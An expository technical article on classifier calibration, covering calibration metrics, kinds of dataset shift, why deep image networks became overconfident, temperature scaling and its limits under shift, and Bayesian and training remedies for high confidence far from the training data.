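# Classifier confidence under sample bias and changing inputs, and why critical deployments need calibration

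## What a classifier's confidence means and how inputs shift

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a skin lesion "benign" or "malignant", or a phone app "harmless" or "malware". A deep classifier uses a neural network with many layers, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of labelled examples. Along with its answer, the network outputs a probability for every class. The probability of the class it picks is its *confidence*. Doctors, engineers and other software use that number to decide whether to act on an answer or check it first.

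Confidence helps with that decision only if it matches how often the answers are right, which statisticians call *calibration*. On new data that resemble the training data, a network's confidence can match well, sometimes after a small adjustment. It can still be badly wrong if the training sample left out some kinds of cases, or if the inputs change once the system is in use, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, cloud drifts between a satellite and the ground, or malware authors rewrite their code. The network then makes more mistakes, often without becoming less confident.

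Calibration is an older idea than machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces it to weather forecasting and reprints a 1920 table that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. In 15 of them, the stated chance of rain was between 40% and 49%, and it rained after 8 of those 15, or 53%. One day's weather couldn't show that any of those forecasts was wrong, so checking calibration requires many cases, which is still one of the difficulties with it.

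### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network outputs one raw score per class, the *logit*. Write the logits for $K$ classes as $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. For instance, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, with a confidence of 0.66.

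Doubling all three logits leaves the same class on top but raises its confidence to 0.86. Nothing in the formula makes either figure correct. Softmax always produces numbers in the form of probabilities, but only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether they match how often the classifier is right. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, also rescales the logits, dividing them all by one constant. Softmax also divides the whole probability among the listed classes. If a network trained only to distinguish cats from dogs is given a chest X-ray, its two numbers will still add up to one, although neither answer can be right. Such an input is *out-of-distribution*, meaning that it comes from a different distribution from the training data.

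### What calibration requires

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work uses. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

About 80 of every 100 predictions made with 0.8 confidence should be correct. A classifier is *overconfident* if its mean confidence is higher than its accuracy.

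The probability on the left side is taken over some distribution of inputs and labels, so a classifier is calibrated only with respect to a particular population of cases. A test that certifies a network as calibrated does so only for the data in the test. Much of the trouble with changing inputs comes from forgetting that calibration depends on the population.

This definition, which covers only the top class, is also the weakest of the three that Silva Filho and colleagues set out. *Classwise* calibration applies the same requirement to each class's probability separately, and *multiclass* calibration applies it to the whole list of probabilities at once. Suppose a network gives a skin lesion 0.7 for an ordinary mole, 0.2 for a harmless keratosis and 0.1 for melanoma. The weakest definition constrains only the 0.7, so the melanoma probability could be 0.1 when it should be 0.25, and that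 may be the number a dermatologist cares about most.

### Three ways to measure the error

Confidence varies continuously, so a test set will rarely contain many predictions with exactly the same value. The usual measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), gets round this by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For each bin $B_m$ it compares the share of right answers with the mean confidence, and it weights the gaps by the size of the bin:

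$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, 600 at a confidence of 0.95 and 400 at 0.70. The upper half of the table uses *in-distribution* test data, meaning data from the same distribution as the training data, and the lower half uses inputs that have shifted.

| Data | Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
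|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| In-distribution | 0.70 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| After the shift | 0.95 | 600 | 390 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| After the shift | 0.70 | 400 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Before the shift, ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. Afterwards it is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.26. Accuracy over all 1,000 cases falls from 81% to 59%, but the mean confidence stays at 0.85. An operator who watched only the confidences would see no change. Somebody has to collect true labels for the new data to detect the drop in accuracy.

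ECE is probably popular because it is easy to read, but a useless model can score perfectly on it. If 10% of patients have a disease, a program that outputs "healthy" with 0.9 confidence for every patient has an ECE of zero because it is right 90% of the time, yet it never finds a sick person. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on adjusting classifier uncertainty, points out that any model that always outputs the overall class frequencies has an ECE of zero. Bins can also hide errors. If a bin contains 50 predictions at 0.92 that are all right and 50 at 0.98 of which 45 are right, its accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.95.

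Small samples instead inflate ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated model shows some ECE, because the share of right answers in each bin fluctuates by chance. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, estimates this effect by simulation. It keeps the model's confidences and redraws the outcomes 200 times, counting each answer as right with probability equal to its stated confidence. It then divides the model's real ECE by the average ECE of these simulated data sets, which is what a calibrated model would get on average. Under perfect calibration the ratio averages 1, but it can reach about 1.5 by chance. An ECE of 0.03 from a few hundred cases is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

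The *Brier score* needs no bins. For one case it adds up the squared distances between the predicted probabilities and the true label, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2$$

Researchers average the Brier score over the test set, and lower is better. (Some divide by the number of classes, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.) *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) notes that the score barely reacts to errors about rare events. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 cases and a model puts the chance at 1 in 100. The model's estimate is ten times too high, but its expected Brier score is only about 8% worse than that of a model with the true figure.

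*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL, also log-loss or cross-entropy) looks only at the probability that the model gave to the class that turned out to be true:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Most networks train by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL). It does react to the rare fault, and the same tenfold mistake makes the expected NLL about 85% worse. However, a single confident miss can outweigh dozens of good predictions. Giving the true class a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, while a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 and a probability of zero adds infinity.

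The Brier score and NLL have a practical advantage over ECE because they are *proper scoring rules*, which means that no model can improve its average score by reporting anything other than the true probabilities. The program that always outputs "healthy, 0.9" scores worse on both than a model that can tell healthy patients from sick ones.

### Uncertainty in the data and uncertainty in the model

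A proper score also splits into parts that help explain what recalibration can achieve. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with ten cases and three classes. Their model gives four cases the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, but only three belong to the favoured class. It gives the other six 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but only one belongs to the favoured class. The mean Brier score is 0.71. Of this, 0.19 is calibration loss, which would vanish after replacing each list of probabilities with the actual class frequencies among the cases that received it. The remaining 0.52 arises because cases from different classes received the same probabilities.

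The same loss of 0.71 can be divided another way. The best possible model for these inputs would still have a loss of 0.45, because some cases with identical inputs have different labels. Researchers call this *data uncertainty* or aleatoric uncertainty, and more training examples don't reduce it. A typical source is a photograph too blurred to show the difference between two species. The other 0.26 is how much worse this model does than the best one, and it corresponds to *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. Recalibration removes 0.19 of that 0.26. It can't remove the last 0.07, because the six cases in the second group include two kinds of input that the model treats alike, and only a better model would separate them.

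Confidence is a single number, so it does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. A value of 0.6 may mean that the image is blurred, or that the network was trained on only three examples of this condition. The second kind is more dangerous when inputs shift, because training rewards good probabilities on the training inputs and nothing in the loss directly requires low confidence elsewhere.

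### How inputs and labels shift

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the label and $P(x, y)$ their joint distribution. *Dataset shift* is any difference between this distribution in training and in use. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found researchers using half a dozen names for the idea, and sometimes one name for different ideas. They proposed definitions based on the two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

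$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

In *covariate shift*, the input distribution $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a roadside camera classifies vehicles, and 90% of its training pictures show daylight, but in December half of its pictures show darkness. Dark pictures are more common, but the probability that a given picture shows a particular type of vehicle is unchanged. A network that had learned $P(y \mid x)$ exactly would stay calibrated. But suppose the network assigns 0.9 confidence to every prediction, and is right on 95% of daylight pictures and 45% of dark ones. On the training mix it is right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. On the December mix it is right only 70% of the time but still assigns 0.9, because its underconfidence on daylight pictures no longer offsets its overconfidence on dark ones.

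*Label shift* (prior probability shift in Moreno-Torres and colleagues' terms) means that the class frequencies $P(y)$ change while the inputs within each class look the same. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. If malignant and benign tumours each look the same in both settings, a scan that correctly indicates a 50% risk at a cancer centre indicates a risk of only about 24% at an ordinary hospital, because the odds fall in proportion to the ratio of malignant to benign tumours. A model that still gives 50% at the ordinary hospital overstates the risk by about a factor of two, and correcting it requires the class frequencies there.

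*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, $P(y \mid x)$. A heart patient of a given age and state of health is less likely to die in surgery today than twenty years ago, because anaesthesia and aftercare have improved. Even a good model from back then would now overestimate the risk. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered concept drift the hardest of the three, and they thought cases where both factors change at once were impossible to solve at the time.

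*Sample bias* is a cause of shift rather than another kind of shift. It occurs when the collection process over-represents some cases and under-represents others. For example, a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default knows the outcome only for applicants it approved. The harm depends on what drove the selection. Leaving out cases at random causes no shift. Selection that depends only on the input can produce covariate shift, selection that depends only on the label can produce label shift, and selection that depends on both can produce any kind of shift. If the bank rejected every applicant of some type, reweighting can't correct the gap, because the data contain no examples of that type.

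These types of shift can overlap in real data. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of how such shifts affect estimates of class frequencies, points out that the same change can meet the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift. This can happen when the input fully determines the label. More cases of one class then means more inputs of one kind, while the distribution of labels given inputs and the distribution of inputs given labels both stay the same. Distinguishing the types of shift is still useful because each suggests a different correction.

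### One stream, several shifts

A deployed classifier receives inputs over months or years. This stream is *nonstationary* if the joint distribution depends on time, $P_t(x, y)$, and then any of the factors above can change. For example, suppose a firm trains a spam filter in January and never updates it. In March the firm opens an office in Madrid, and a tenth of its mail is suddenly in Spanish. This is covariate shift, because any given message is as likely to be spam as before, but the filter was trained on few messages like these. In June label shift occurs when a spam campaign triples the volume of junk using the old templates. By September there is also concept drift, because spammers have copied the wording of real invoices and a text that used to be harmless is now usually fraud. In practice the three overlap and come without warning.

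Moreno-Torres and colleagues single out spam filtering and network intrusion detection because an opponent there actively tries to make new data unlike the old. Using the model can also change the data. Van Calster and colleagues note that if a hospital uses predicted risks to pick patients for extra care, and the care works, fewer of those patients fall ill, which makes the predictions look too high.

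Medical records give some idea of the size of these effects. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite a check of the model on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. A changing mix of patients can hardly explain this alone, so the relation between risk factors and death probably drifted somewhat.

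EuroSCORE's c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout the record. The c-statistic is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering. Models for kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, built on admissions from 2003 and followed to 2012, show the same pattern. Their c-statistics held at roughly 0.75, but they overestimated the risk more and more as the actual rate of injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, on a Polish intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020, also reports that the model still ordered patients well but came to predict too many deaths. The study calls this *level drift*, which re-estimating one baseline figure can fix. Structural drift requires refitting the model because the weights of the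 risk factors have changed.

These are mostly conventional risk models, and deep networks that classify images may well also stop ranking cases correctly if the images change enough. Still, the records show why it is risky to monitor only a single performance figure, as is common.

### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Accuracy, ranking and calibration are separate properties. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Ranking is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual rate of right answers. A model that is right 60% of the time and always outputs a confidence of 0.6 has perfect calibration, poor accuracy and no ranking ability. Another model might be right 90% of the time, with a confidence of 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one. It is accurate and ranks perfectly, but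 its confidence is far too high on the wrong answers, so anyone who trusts an answer given at 0.98 will be wrong every time.

Which of these a system needs depends on how people use the classifier's confidence. In critical deployments, the most important use is *abstention*, which means withholding the automatic answer and passing the case to a person or another check.

### Why the number itself matters: the cost of acting

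Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs 100, acting on a right one costs nothing, and a human review costs 5 and always finds the right answer. If $p$ is the chance that the classifier is right, acting costs $100(1 - p)$ on average. That beats a review, or at least equals it, when

$$100(1 - p) \le 5, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \ge 0.95.$$

With an error cost $e$ and a review cost $r$, the threshold is $1 - r/e$. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the rule to C.-K. Chow in 1957. The rule only requires the estimated probability to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 0.8, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

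An overconfident model can lead the system to act on cases it should review. Say the classifier outputs 0.97 for a group of cases but is right on only 80% of them. The rule says to act, at an expected cost of 3 per case. The actual cost is 100 × 0.20 = 20 per case, while reviewing every case without a classifier would have cost 5 per case. In the worked example above, the 600 predictions at 0.95 are at break-even before the shift. After the shift, they cost 35 each, or 21,000 in total, compared with 3,000 for reviewing them all, and the increase can't be detected from the classifier's outputs.

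The rule rests on simplifications. Reviewers make mistakes, and they are likely to make more of them when the input lacks information. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates *ambiguity rejection*, where the model cannot pin down the relation between input and label, from *novelty rejection*, where the input is unlike anything in training. A radiologist may do no better than the network on a blurred scan, but should do much better on a clear scan from an unfamiliar machine. Some errors also do more harm than others. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so the threshold for acting on a suspicion may be as low as a 10% risk. The rule still needs a correct probability, but these complications change where on the scale it has to be correct.

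This is also why a low ECE doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) proved that under no assumption about costs does ECE rank models in the same order as their value for yes-or-no decisions. The total cost of decisions is a sum over individual cases, whereas the effect of one prediction on ECE depends on the others in its bin. The Brier score does match the order of value if all ratios between the costs of the two kinds of error are weighted equally. Accuracy matches it only if both errors are equally bad, and NLL puts most weight on situations where one of them does almost no harm. When a system's costs are known, a more direct check is to count how many recent labelled cases above the threshold are right.

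Ranking also determines how many cases the system can handle by itself, its *acceptance rate*. A classifier with 81% accuracy and perfect ordering could accept 81% of its cases without error. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study why real models fall short of that limit. They find that temperature scaling and similar adjustments barely help, because they rescale the confidences and rarely change their order. But their comparison fixes the acceptance rate, and calibration still matters when a deployment fixes the confidence threshold instead. If a hospital has only enough staff to review the 20% least certain scans, only the order matters, and rescaling hardly changes which scans the staff review. If the hospital instead sets a threshold of 0.95 based on costs, rescaling changes how many scans exceed it, and poorly calibrated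 confidences cause the wrong number of scans to skip the radiologist's review.

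## Why image networks became overconfident, and what temperature scaling repairs

Neural networks used to be a good choice for anyone who needed calibrated probabilities. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten kinds of classifier on eight yes-or-no problems, including two medical data sets and one from a particle accelerator. Each model learned from only 4,000 cases. The paper's *reliability diagrams* plot predicted probabilities against the actual share of positive cases, so a calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. The small networks followed the diagonal closely, and recalibration seemed to help a little on only one of the eight problems. Boosted decision trees, by contrast, pulled probabilities towards the middle, and naive Bayes pushed them towards 0 and 1. The diagrams show only the best-calibrated version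 of each method for each problem, so a typical small network may have done worse.

Twelve years later Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. They tested networks on six image data sets and several of text. Their clearest comparison used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had a mean confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet from 2016 was more accurate, but its mean confidence was much higher than its accuracy. The table shows the ECE of some of their networks before and after temperature scaling, the correction they recommended.

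| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.004 | 0.002 |
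| News articles (20 News) | Word-averaging network | 0.080 | 0.041 |

CIFAR-100 is the most extreme case. On CIFAR-10, the deep network was only somewhat worse calibrated than the old one. On house numbers it had almost no calibration error, partly because mean confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the error rate, and that network misclassified only 2% of its test images.

### Why training keeps raising confidence

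Guo and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. ECE grew as they made a ResNet deeper or wider. It also grew when they added batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training, although accuracy improved slightly. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced ECE, which kept falling well past the amount of weight decay that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim to have shown causation, but they proposed a mechanism that fits all these results.

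A large network can eventually classify almost every training image correctly, but the NLL that training minimises is still above zero. The easiest way to lower it is to make the logits bigger, so training keeps increasing the network's confidence even when there are no more training errors to fix. For example, raising the probability of a training image's true class from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts that image's loss from 0.105 to 0.010, and raising it to 0.999 cuts the loss to 0.001.

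Raising confidence can increase the loss on new images, because some of the answers are wrong. Suppose a two-class network is right on every training image and on 73% of test images, and gives all its answers the same confidence. Raising that confidence from 0.73 to 0.99 cuts the average training loss from 0.31 to 0.01. The average test loss rises from 0.58 to 1.25, because the network now assigns the true class a probability of only 0.01 on the 27% of test images it gets wrong.

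A 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 shows this happening. After 250 passes through the data, Guo and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each training step), and both the test error and the test NLL immediately dropped. The test NLL then rose again, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. An engineer who picks the version with the best accuracy will therefore pick one with inflated confidence. Such a network still overfits, but the overfitting makes its probabilities worse without making its classifications less accurate.

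Size alone probably doesn't determine how overconfident a network will be. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical results on large logistic-regression models in which calibration worsens and then improves as parameters are added, though these results may not carry over to deep networks.

### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling leaves the network alone and corrects its outputs with a single number, the temperature $T$:

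1. Train the network as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on a calibration set (labelled data held out from training) and store the logits $z_i$ for each case.
3. Find the $T > 0$ that minimises the NLL of the rescaled probabilities:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\,\text{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

4. Divide the logits of every later input by $\hat{T}$ before applying softmax.

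If a network outputs logits of 4, 1 and 0, its confidence at $T = 1$, which leaves the logits unchanged, is $e^4/(e^4 + e^1 + e^0) = 54.6/58.3 = 0.94$. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to $7.39/10.04 = 0.74$. As $T$ grows, the three probabilities approach one third each. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, to 0.997 at $T = 0.5$. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

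Fitting the temperature takes a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. At the best temperature, the average loss on the calibration set equals the average loss we would expect if the rescaled probabilities were correct.

A unique best temperature exists if the network gets at least one calibration case wrong. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as $T$ goes to zero, and the procedure pushes every confidence to 1. This can easily happen with a small calibration set. A network with 97% accuracy has about a 22% chance of getting all of 50 calibration cases right. Mattei and Loureiro mention a simple safeguard of requiring $T \ge 1$, so that scaling can never raise confidence.

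Temperature scaling works with one fitted number, and adding more can make calibration worse. Guo and colleagues also tried *matrix scaling*, which replaces the division with a full linear map of the logits. For 100 classes, the map has 10,100 parameters, which they fitted on 5,000 images. On CIFAR-100, it raised the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255. Later work made matrix scaling competitive through careful regularisation, but it can still change which class ranks first. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never does, so anything more flexible must be nonlinear or risk reducing accuracy.

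The idea behind temperature scaling goes back further than most of its users trace it. In 1958, the statistician David Cox fitted the same parameter to check the forecasts of two-class models, and medical researchers still use versions of his test.

### Why one constant can't follow a shift

Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution. The temperature depends only on the calibration set and stays constant once fitted, so the confidence for a new input depends only on that input's logits.

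Suppose a road-sign classifier uses a temperature of $T = 2$, fitted on clear photographs. Images with logits of 4, 1 and 0 get a confidence of 0.74, and the classifier is right on 74% of them. In fog, some images produce the same logits and get the same confidence, but the classifier is right on only 54% of them. The right temperature for these foggy images would be about 4, but finding it directly requires labelled foggy images. If half of the incoming images are foggy and half are clear, no single temperature suits both, and a temperature between 2 and 4 would leave the classifier underconfident on clear images and overconfident on foggy ones.

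A fitted temperature often still helps a little after a mild shift, because a network that was overconfident before the shift usually remains so. In Google's 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods, this benefit faded as images became more corrupted.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large class of networks becomes highly confident on inputs far from anything seen in training, where they should be unsure.

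A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The rest of a ReLU network only multiplies, adds, averages or takes a maximum, so for any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network is a linear map plus a constant. Because there are finitely many such patterns, the space of inputs splits into finitely many flat-sided regions. In each region the logits are $f(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ are specific to that region.

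Now take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so the ray can't return to a region it has left. After finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good. From there on, each logit is a straight-line function of $\alpha$. Write $v_k$ for the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$, and let $k$ be the class whose logit grows fastest. Its probability is

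$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} e^{\alpha \langle v_l - v_k,\, x\rangle + a_l - a_k}}$$

Every product $\langle v_l - v_k, x\rangle$ is negative, so the exponentials shrink to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and average or max pooling. It assumes that inputs can grow without limit and that no two classes have identical rows in $V$ within any region. Identical rows would be very unusual in a trained network. The result holds for almost every $x$, with exceptions such as exact ties between classes.

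With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of $1/(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.88$. If the input grows fivefold and the constant terms are negligible, the gap becomes 10 and the confidence 0.99995. A temperature of 2 halves the gap to 5, which lowers the confidence to 0.993, but scaling the original input tenfold brings it back to 0.99995. With any fixed temperature, confidence still approaches 1 as the input grows. A rule that abstains when confidence is low won't reject these inputs either, because their confidence is high.

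Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To measure how soon the effect appears, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then moved the scaled pixels back into the valid range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the data set, still got a confidence above 95%. So the problem can affect valid images, at least strange ones constructed for the purpose.

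High confidence far from the training data isn't inevitable. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, an older design whose units respond only near stored examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes as an input moves away from the data. They considered getting a similar guarantee for modern networks an important open problem.

### A Bayesian last layer

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) gave a partial answer soon afterwards. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, as if the data had determined them exactly. A Bayesian method instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions over it. Doing this for a whole network takes a lot of computation, but Kristiadi and colleagues showed that it is enough to do it for the last layer, which turns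 the network's internal features into a logit.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of input $x$, and give the last-layer weights a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For two classes, the averaged prediction is approximately $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ and

$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^\top \phi(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)}}$$

The numerator is the ordinary logit. The term $\phi^\top \Sigma \phi$ is the variance of that logit, so uncertain weights shrink it towards zero. If the features grow by a factor $\alpha$, the numerator grows by $\alpha$ and the variance by $\alpha^2$, so the square root eventually grows by $\alpha$ as well. The two growth rates cancel, and the confidence levels off below a bound:

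$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \sigma(|z(\alpha x)|) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, which is the variance in the direction where the weights are known most precisely. The bound follows because the numerator is at most $\lVert\mu\rVert\lVert\phi\rVert$ and the variance is at least $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\lVert\phi\rVert^2$.

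Suppose the earlier gap of 2 has a variance of 1. The softened logit is $2/\sqrt{1.39} = 1.69$, and the confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.84. With features five times as large, the confidence is 0.954, compared with 0.99995 for the ordinary network, and it never exceeds 0.961 however far the input moves. A variance of 4 would lower that ceiling to 0.83, but it would also cut the confidence on the original input to 0.78. The ceiling therefore depends on how the variance is tuned, and a small variance leaves it close to 1, while a large one makes the network underconfident on ordinary data.

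Kristiadi and colleagues estimated $\Sigma$ from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, which requires no retraining. They used random noise to tune the prior variance, which sets the spread of the weights. They tested a network that separates two similar CIFAR-10 classes on noise scaled a hundredfold. Its mean confidence was 0.99 without changes, 0.98 after temperature scaling and 0.51 with the Bayesian last layer. But the Bayesian last layer also lowered mean confidence on normal test images, from 0.96 to 0.76.

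The proof covers only two classes. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the method still worked on scaled noise, reducing confidence from 0.99 to 0.17. With ten handwritten digits it failed, and confidence stayed at 0.999, although a slower version that treats every layer as uncertain reduced it to 0.56. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer version took 23 seconds to fit and raised the time for predicting the whole test set from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, compared with 100 seconds or more for the versions that cover all layers.

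### Why mild shifts need another explanation

I think the ReLU theorem explains little of the overconfidence on blurred scans or foggy roads. The theorem describes a limit and doesn't give the confidence for an input at any particular distance. Fog and blur also mostly bring neighbouring pixel values closer together, rather than multiplying them all by a large factor. Overconfidence after a mild shift usually means that accuracy fell more than confidence did, and the theorem doesn't involve accuracy.

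The results of Hein and colleagues support this reading. Their remedy, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), also teaches the network to give all classes equal probability on noise images and on the nearby images where it is most confident. The table shows the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The images in the lower four rows are from outside the training task.

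| Test images | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The remedy nearly eliminated confidence on noise and greatly reduced it on house numbers, but it made no difference on ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things. A network can apparently learn to assign low confidence to inputs far from its training data while remaining just as confident about inputs that resemble that data, which make up most of the inputs in a real deployment.

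A better model of mild shift comes from research on graph neural networks, which classify items such as user accounts by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, analyses a two-class case in which the logit follows a bell curve around $+m$ for one class and $-m$ for the other, both with variance $s^2$. If the network gives a logit of $t$, its confidence is $\sigma(t)$. By Bayes' rule, the actual chance that the answer is right is

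$$\sigma(\kappa t), \qquad \kappa = \frac{2m}{s^2}$$

The network is calibrated if $\kappa = 1$, overconfident if $\kappa < 1$ and underconfident if $\kappa > 1$. The best temperature is $1/\kappa$. Extra noise in the inputs increases $s^2$ without changing $m$, so $\kappa$ falls. Each logit is then weaker evidence, even though the logits are as large as before or larger.

In one of the settings that Bahi uses for simulations, 80% of links join accounts of the same class, and the separation between the classes equals the noise in the features. Doubling the variance of that noise gives $\kappa = 0.62$. A logit of 3 still means a confidence of 0.95, but only 87% of such answers are right. If the noise stays the same and the share of same-class links drops to 60%, $\kappa$ is 0.28 and only 70% are right. If the share rises to 90%, $\kappa$ is 1.6 and the network becomes underconfident, so shift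 doesn't always produce overconfidence. (Bahi calls the added noise covariate shift. Strictly speaking it also changes the probability of each label given the input, so it doesn't meet the usual definition.)

The formula comes from a linear classifier on idealised data. The argument about noise probably applies broadly to image networks, although their logits are unlikely to follow two neat bell curves. Bahi also tested five real graphs with added noise and compared ECE under four treatments.

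| Graph | No scaling | Temperature from the old data | Temperature without new labels | Temperature from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

A single temperature was enough on every graph when it came from labelled data collected after the shift. Scaling therefore remains adequate, but knowledge of the accuracy after the shift is missing. The temperature from the old data did better than the paper's strong language suggests, helping on four of the five graphs and making things worse on the other.

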